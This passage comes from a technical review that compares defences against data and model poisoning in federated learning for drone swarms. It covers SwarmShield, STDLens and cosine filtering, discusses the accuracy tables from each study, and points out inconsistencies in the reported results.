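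Clustering mattered most under PGD. Without it, SwarmShield scored 8.7 points below plain averaging. Justine and colleagues explain that the trust model then learned normal behavior from all updates, including the attackers', and so treated the attackers' updates as trustworthy. The explanation makes sense, but this version of SwarmShield differs from the one described earlier. It clusters by density instead of with k-means, bases trust on an estimated probability distribution, and is described as using a server.

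Justine and colleagues then raised the share of attackers from zero to 90%, with SwarmShield on throughout:

| Attackers | Noise | FGSM | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 80.8% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 72.9% | 76.5% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 68.8% | 67.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 70.6% | 50.7% | 1.9% |

With 30% attackers, accuracy was two or three percentage points lower than with none. The sweep has no matching results for plain averaging, so it's unclear how much the filter helped. The noise attack seems to have been weak, because the model in the last row still reached 70.6% with far more attackers than such a filter can tolerate.

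Under label flipping, accuracy collapsed to 2.4% once attackers made up half the group, the point at which a median also fails. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so the lower score means the model had learned to avoid the correct answer, although Justine and colleagues describe the result as random guessing. This could happen if the filter treated the attackers as the main group and excluded the honest participants. Justine and colleagues conclude that SwarmShield shows "graceful degradation even with 50% malicious nodes", which is true of noise and FGSM but not of label flipping.

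### Skin images and heartbeats

The three-computer tests also covered DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 small images of skin lesions in seven classes, and TwoLeadECG, a set of heartbeat recordings in two classes. Each cell gives accuracy without SwarmShield, then with it.

| Attack | Skin lesions | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% / 74.7% | 99.3% / 98.8% |
| Label flipping | 72.9% / 73.8% | 40.8% / 2.0% |
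| Noise | 74.6% / 74.5% | 91.1% / 99.7% |
| FGSM | 73.7% / 74.3% | 86.8% / 98.2% |
| PGD | 73.6% / 74.4% | 93.2% / 50.0% |

On skin lesions, SwarmShield's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.9. The standard test set has about 2,000 images, so the sampling error is about one point for an accuracy near 74%. The attacks again did little damage, so the filter had little to recover. Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because a model could score about 67% by labeling every image as the same common kind of mole.

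The heartbeat data are unrelated to object recognition, but some of the attacks on them did real harm. SwarmShield helped considerably against noise and FGSM, but it made the damage from label flipping and PGD much worse. The model with 2.0% accuracy had learned the attacker's labels almost perfectly, because with only two classes, reversing every answer would make it 98% accurate.

Justine and colleagues say the filter failed because updates trained on mislabelled recordings look much like honest ones. This would explain a filter that didn't help, but not a fall in accuracy from 40.8% to 2.0%. The filter more likely reduced the weight of the honest participants, although they outnumbered the attacker two to one.

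### Tests on robot computers and drones

In another experiment, several Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers often found in robots) trained MobileNetV3-Small, a compact image network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They exchanged models through ROS 2, a software framework for robots. The experiment's designers call this setup a swarm, but a laptop acted as a central server and combined all the updates.

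One worker attacked by reversing the signs of its gradients. With plain averaging, accuracy was 93% without the attack and 11% with it. When the laptop filtered updates by their average cosine similarity, accuracy under attack rose to about 90%, roughly three points below the accuracy without the attack. Some of the remaining drop may have occurred because the model could no longer learn from the attacker's images.

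The undefended model's loss was 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, which is no better than giving all ten digits the same probability. A reversed update alone should not do this much damage, because with three honest workers and one attacker, the average would still be half the honest step. The result would make more sense if the attacker had reversed all the parameters of its model instead of only the change. Averaging would then halve every parameter in each round.

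A cosine filter easily detects sign reversal. Suppose four workers' honest updates have a pairwise cosine of 0.5, and one worker reverses its update. The reversed update's average cosine with the others is −0.5, while each honest update's average is 0.17. An update that was only enlarged would still pass, because cosine doesn't depend on magnitude.

The reported false positive rate was about 0.01, and the false negative rate was about 0.10. These rates measure the model's mistakes on digits, not how often the filter rejected honest workers. If a model is 90% accurate on ten equally common digits and spreads its errors evenly, it misses 10% of the images of each digit and wrongly reports each digit in about 1.1% of the images that show a different one. Measuring how much accuracy is lost to false rejections would require running the filter without an attacker. Filtering increased the average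 running time only slightly, from about 34 to 35 minutes.

*Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption*, a master's thesis on drone swarms, comes closer to field conditions. It tests a set of defences called FL-Defend at AERPAW, a US test site for drones and wireless networks. Accuracy reached up to 91.1% when attackers poisoned the training data. The defence behind this result was adversarial training, which teaches a model to label deliberately altered images correctly, not an outlier filter. It also increased processor use by up to 233% in tests with active drones, a heavy load for a battery-powered machine. The thesis is under embargo until 1 December 2026, and its public abstract gives no accuracy for the undefended model, so the benefit of the defence is unknown.

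### Attacks at the beginning, middle and end

In most of these experiments, the attackers are active in every round. Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared attackers active throughout training with those active only in the middle or final 30% of rounds. They trained eight kinds of model on MNIST for ten rounds, with a central server and 50 or 100 clients, a quarter of which were attackers.

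One attack replaced each digit's label with the next digit. Another sent altered updates, scaled up to pull the shared model towards a randomly initialised one. In a third, attackers generated images of digits missing from their own data and mislabelled them, but this had little effect on most models.

The outlier detector examined each client's loss and its precision, recall and F1 for each digit, rather than distances between updates, and learned a boundary around normal values. Mapakshi and colleagues trained it on records of honest and malicious clients from the same experiments, and it classified 97% of clients correctly. An operator would rarely have such records of a new attack. The server would also need labelled images to calculate the scores itself, because attackers could lie about theirs.

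The next table gives the accuracy of a convolutional network, a standard type of image model. The network reached 94.5% without an attack. Each cell shows accuracy first without the detector, then with it.

| Attackers active in | Wrong labels | Altered updates |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 88.1% / 92.6% | 9.8% / 81.3% |
| Middle three rounds | 93.9% / 94.3% | 11.5% / 92.6% |
| Last three rounds | 75.6% / 87.9% | 9.5% / 83.2% |

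The detector appears to restore most of the accuracy, but strangely, it restores the same percentage for five different kinds of model. When attackers altered their updates in every round, each model with the detector scored 86.0% of its own attack-free accuracy. Each scored 98.0% when the attacks came in the middle rounds and 88.0% when they came in the last rounds. Without the detector, the same models kept between 10% and 75% of their accuracy when attackers were active in every round.

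Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree this closely. The figures look more like fixed multiples of the attack-free scores than independent measurements, and the paper doesn't explain the pattern, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy the detector restored. The same doubt applies to cases where the detector seemed to reduce accuracy, such as a recurrent network that fell from 90.9% to 83.7% under late label flipping. The attack-free scores are also identical in the tables with and without the detector, so they don't show whether it reduces accuracy in a swarm with no attackers.

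Without the detector, the damage depended on when the attack happened. Wrong labels in the middle rounds lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.6 points, because honest clients had time to repair the model. In the last three rounds, they lowered it by 18.9 points. A swarm that stops training soon after an enemy captures a drone may therefore deploy the model before honest clients can repair it. But more honest rounds don't always repair the model. After altered updates in the middle rounds, the convolutional network finished at 11.5% accuracy, about the same as random guessing.

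### Wrong labels, wrong boxes and missing objects

An object detector offers an attacker more to poison than a classifier does, because each object in a training image has a label and a box, and an annotator can also leave it out altogether. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *STDLens*, tested attacks on all three, with people as the target. The attackers changed only their own training data:

- **Wrong labels:** The attackers relabelled people as potted plants. The detector still found the person but gave the wrong name.
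- **Wrong boxes:** They kept the label "person" but shrank the box by a factor of 0.10. Even if this reduced only the area to a tenth, a perfectly centred box would have an overlap of just 0.10 with the true one, far below the usual threshold of 0.50.
- **Missing objects:** They deleted people from the annotations, so training treated those parts of the image as background. The detector learned to report nothing there.

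Chow and colleagues trained the object detector Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, a public set of photographs with 20 object classes. They divided the images evenly at random among 100 participants, and a central server selected ten of them in each of 200 rounds. The results below show average precision, in per cent, when 20% of participants were attackers.

| Attack | Person, no defence | Person, with STDLens | Car, no defence |
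|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | – | 74.1 |
| Wrong labels | 38.2 | 52.2 | 71.8 |
| Wrong boxes | 18.1 | 52.2 | 72.8 |
| Missing objects | 37.6 | 52.3 | 71.6 |

Wrong bounding boxes did the most damage. Chow and colleagues report that the STDLens defence reduced the resulting drop in average precision for people from 34.47 percentage points to 0.24, though their table gives the first figure as 34.37. Cars were barely affected, so an operator who checked only cars would have missed the attack. Averaged over all 20 classes, the loss for people would lower mean average precision (mAP) by only 1.7 points.

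STDLens preserved slightly less of the detector's accuracy on INRIA Person, a second set of photographs. Average precision was 63.5% without an attack and between 61.3% and 62.0% under attack with STDLens. When 5% of participants deleted people from their annotations, the undefended detector scored 61.1%, so STDLens improved average precision by less than one percentage point.

### How STDLens decides whom to expel

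STDLens examines participants over several rounds instead of judging each update once:

1. The server collects gradients from the detector's output layer for ten rounds.
2. For a class that may be under attack, it reduces these gradients to the two directions in which they vary most and divides them into clusters.
3. It measures how much each participant's gradients change between rounds. Attackers keep teaching the same false answer, so their gradients change less than honest ones. The cluster with less change becomes the suspect.
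4. It estimates the mean and standard deviation of each cluster and marks the region between the clusters as uncertain. Participants in this region go on a watchlist, and the server expels them only if they return to it repeatedly. It expels the other members of the suspect cluster immediately.

Earlier defences expelled the smaller cluster, which can go wrong when the server selects participants at random. With 20 attackers among 100 participants and ten selected per round, attackers form a majority in about 0.4% of rounds. The chance of this happening at least once in 200 rounds is 55%. In one round that Chow and colleagues show, six of the ten selected participants were attackers, so expelling the smaller cluster would have removed the four honest ones.

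STDLens and the two older filters in the comparison all eventually found every attacker, but they differed most clearly in how many honest participants they expelled. STDLens expelled none. When attackers shrank the boxes, only 26% of the participants expelled by the spectral signatures filter were malicious, which implies that it expelled about 57 of the 80 honest participants along with the 20 attackers. When attackers deleted objects, 53% of those expelled by simple clustering were malicious, which implies that it expelled about 18 honest participants.

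Chow and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to avoid detection. Some skipped poisoning 5% to 15% of the time, and others poisoned only 60% or 80% of their images. With STDLens, average precision for people stayed above 51.5% in all these tests. Another group waited until round 100 to begin, and the server had expelled them all by round 130. None of the attackers deliberately varied their gradients from round to round, which would be a natural way to defeat step 3.

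Uneven data could also cause honest participants to be expelled at that step. Each participant in these tests had a random sample of the same photographs. A drone that circles one harbour for hours may send similar gradients every round, just as an attacker does, while the gradients of a drone that moves between forest, fields and port would vary more and look safer. Chow and colleagues found that no honest participants were expelled, but this may not hold for a swarm spread across different terrain.

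A swarm without a server would also have to keep each participant's history as leaders change. A shared ledger could store it, but the drones would have to transmit more data. A group of ten would produce fewer updates per round to cluster, but every drone could take part in each round, so its history would build up faster.

### The results side by side

The final table adds three filters from experiments discussed earlier. Benjamin and colleagues tested COPOD-DOS, Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg, and Mouri and colleagues tested FLAME. All figures are percentages. They are F1 scores for COPOD-DOS, average precision in detecting people for STDLens, and accuracy for the rest. A dash marks a missing figure.

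The last column alone is not enough to rank the filters. Under the same careful attack, by Baruch and colleagues, EnCAgg had a residual loss of 1.0 points and FLAME 64.4, but EnCAgg's test had half the share of attackers and included two participants known in advance to be honest. The two COPOD-DOS rows, both for enlarged updates, show how much one filter's result can vary with the data. Only SwarmShield's three-computer tests clearly used a swarm without a permanent server, and there the attacks on images did too little damage to test the filter. The only object detector in the table was trained through a server.

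| Filter and data | Swarm or server | Task | Attackers | No attack, no filter | No attack, filter | Attack, no filter | Attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmShield, CIFAR-10, PGD | Swarm | Classification | 1 of 3 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| SwarmShield, DermaMNIST, label flipping | Swarm | Classification | 1 of 3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| SwarmShield, CIFAR-10, ten clients, PGD | Unclear | Classification | 3 of 10 | – | – | 75.7 | 78.4 |
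| Cosine filter on Raspberry Pis, MNIST | Server | Classification | 1 worker | 93 | – | 11 | about 90 |
| Detector using loss and F1, MNIST, altered updates in all rounds | Server | Classification | 25% | 94.5 | – | 9.8 | 81.3 (doubtful) |
| COPOD-DOS, EuroSAT | Server | Classification | 2 of 7 | 98 | 93 | 2 | 92 |
| COPOD-DOS, FedISIC | Server | Classification | 2 of 6 | 77 | 49 | 4 | 10 |
| EnCAgg, CIFAR-10 | Server | Classification | Up to 10% | 82.0 | 81.6 | 37.1 | 81.0 |
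| FLAME, CIFAR-10 | Server | Classification | 20% | 86.5 | 84.3 | 47.6 | 22.1 |
| STDLens, PASCAL VOC, wrong boxes | Server | Detection | 20% | 52.4 | – | 18.1 | 52.2 |
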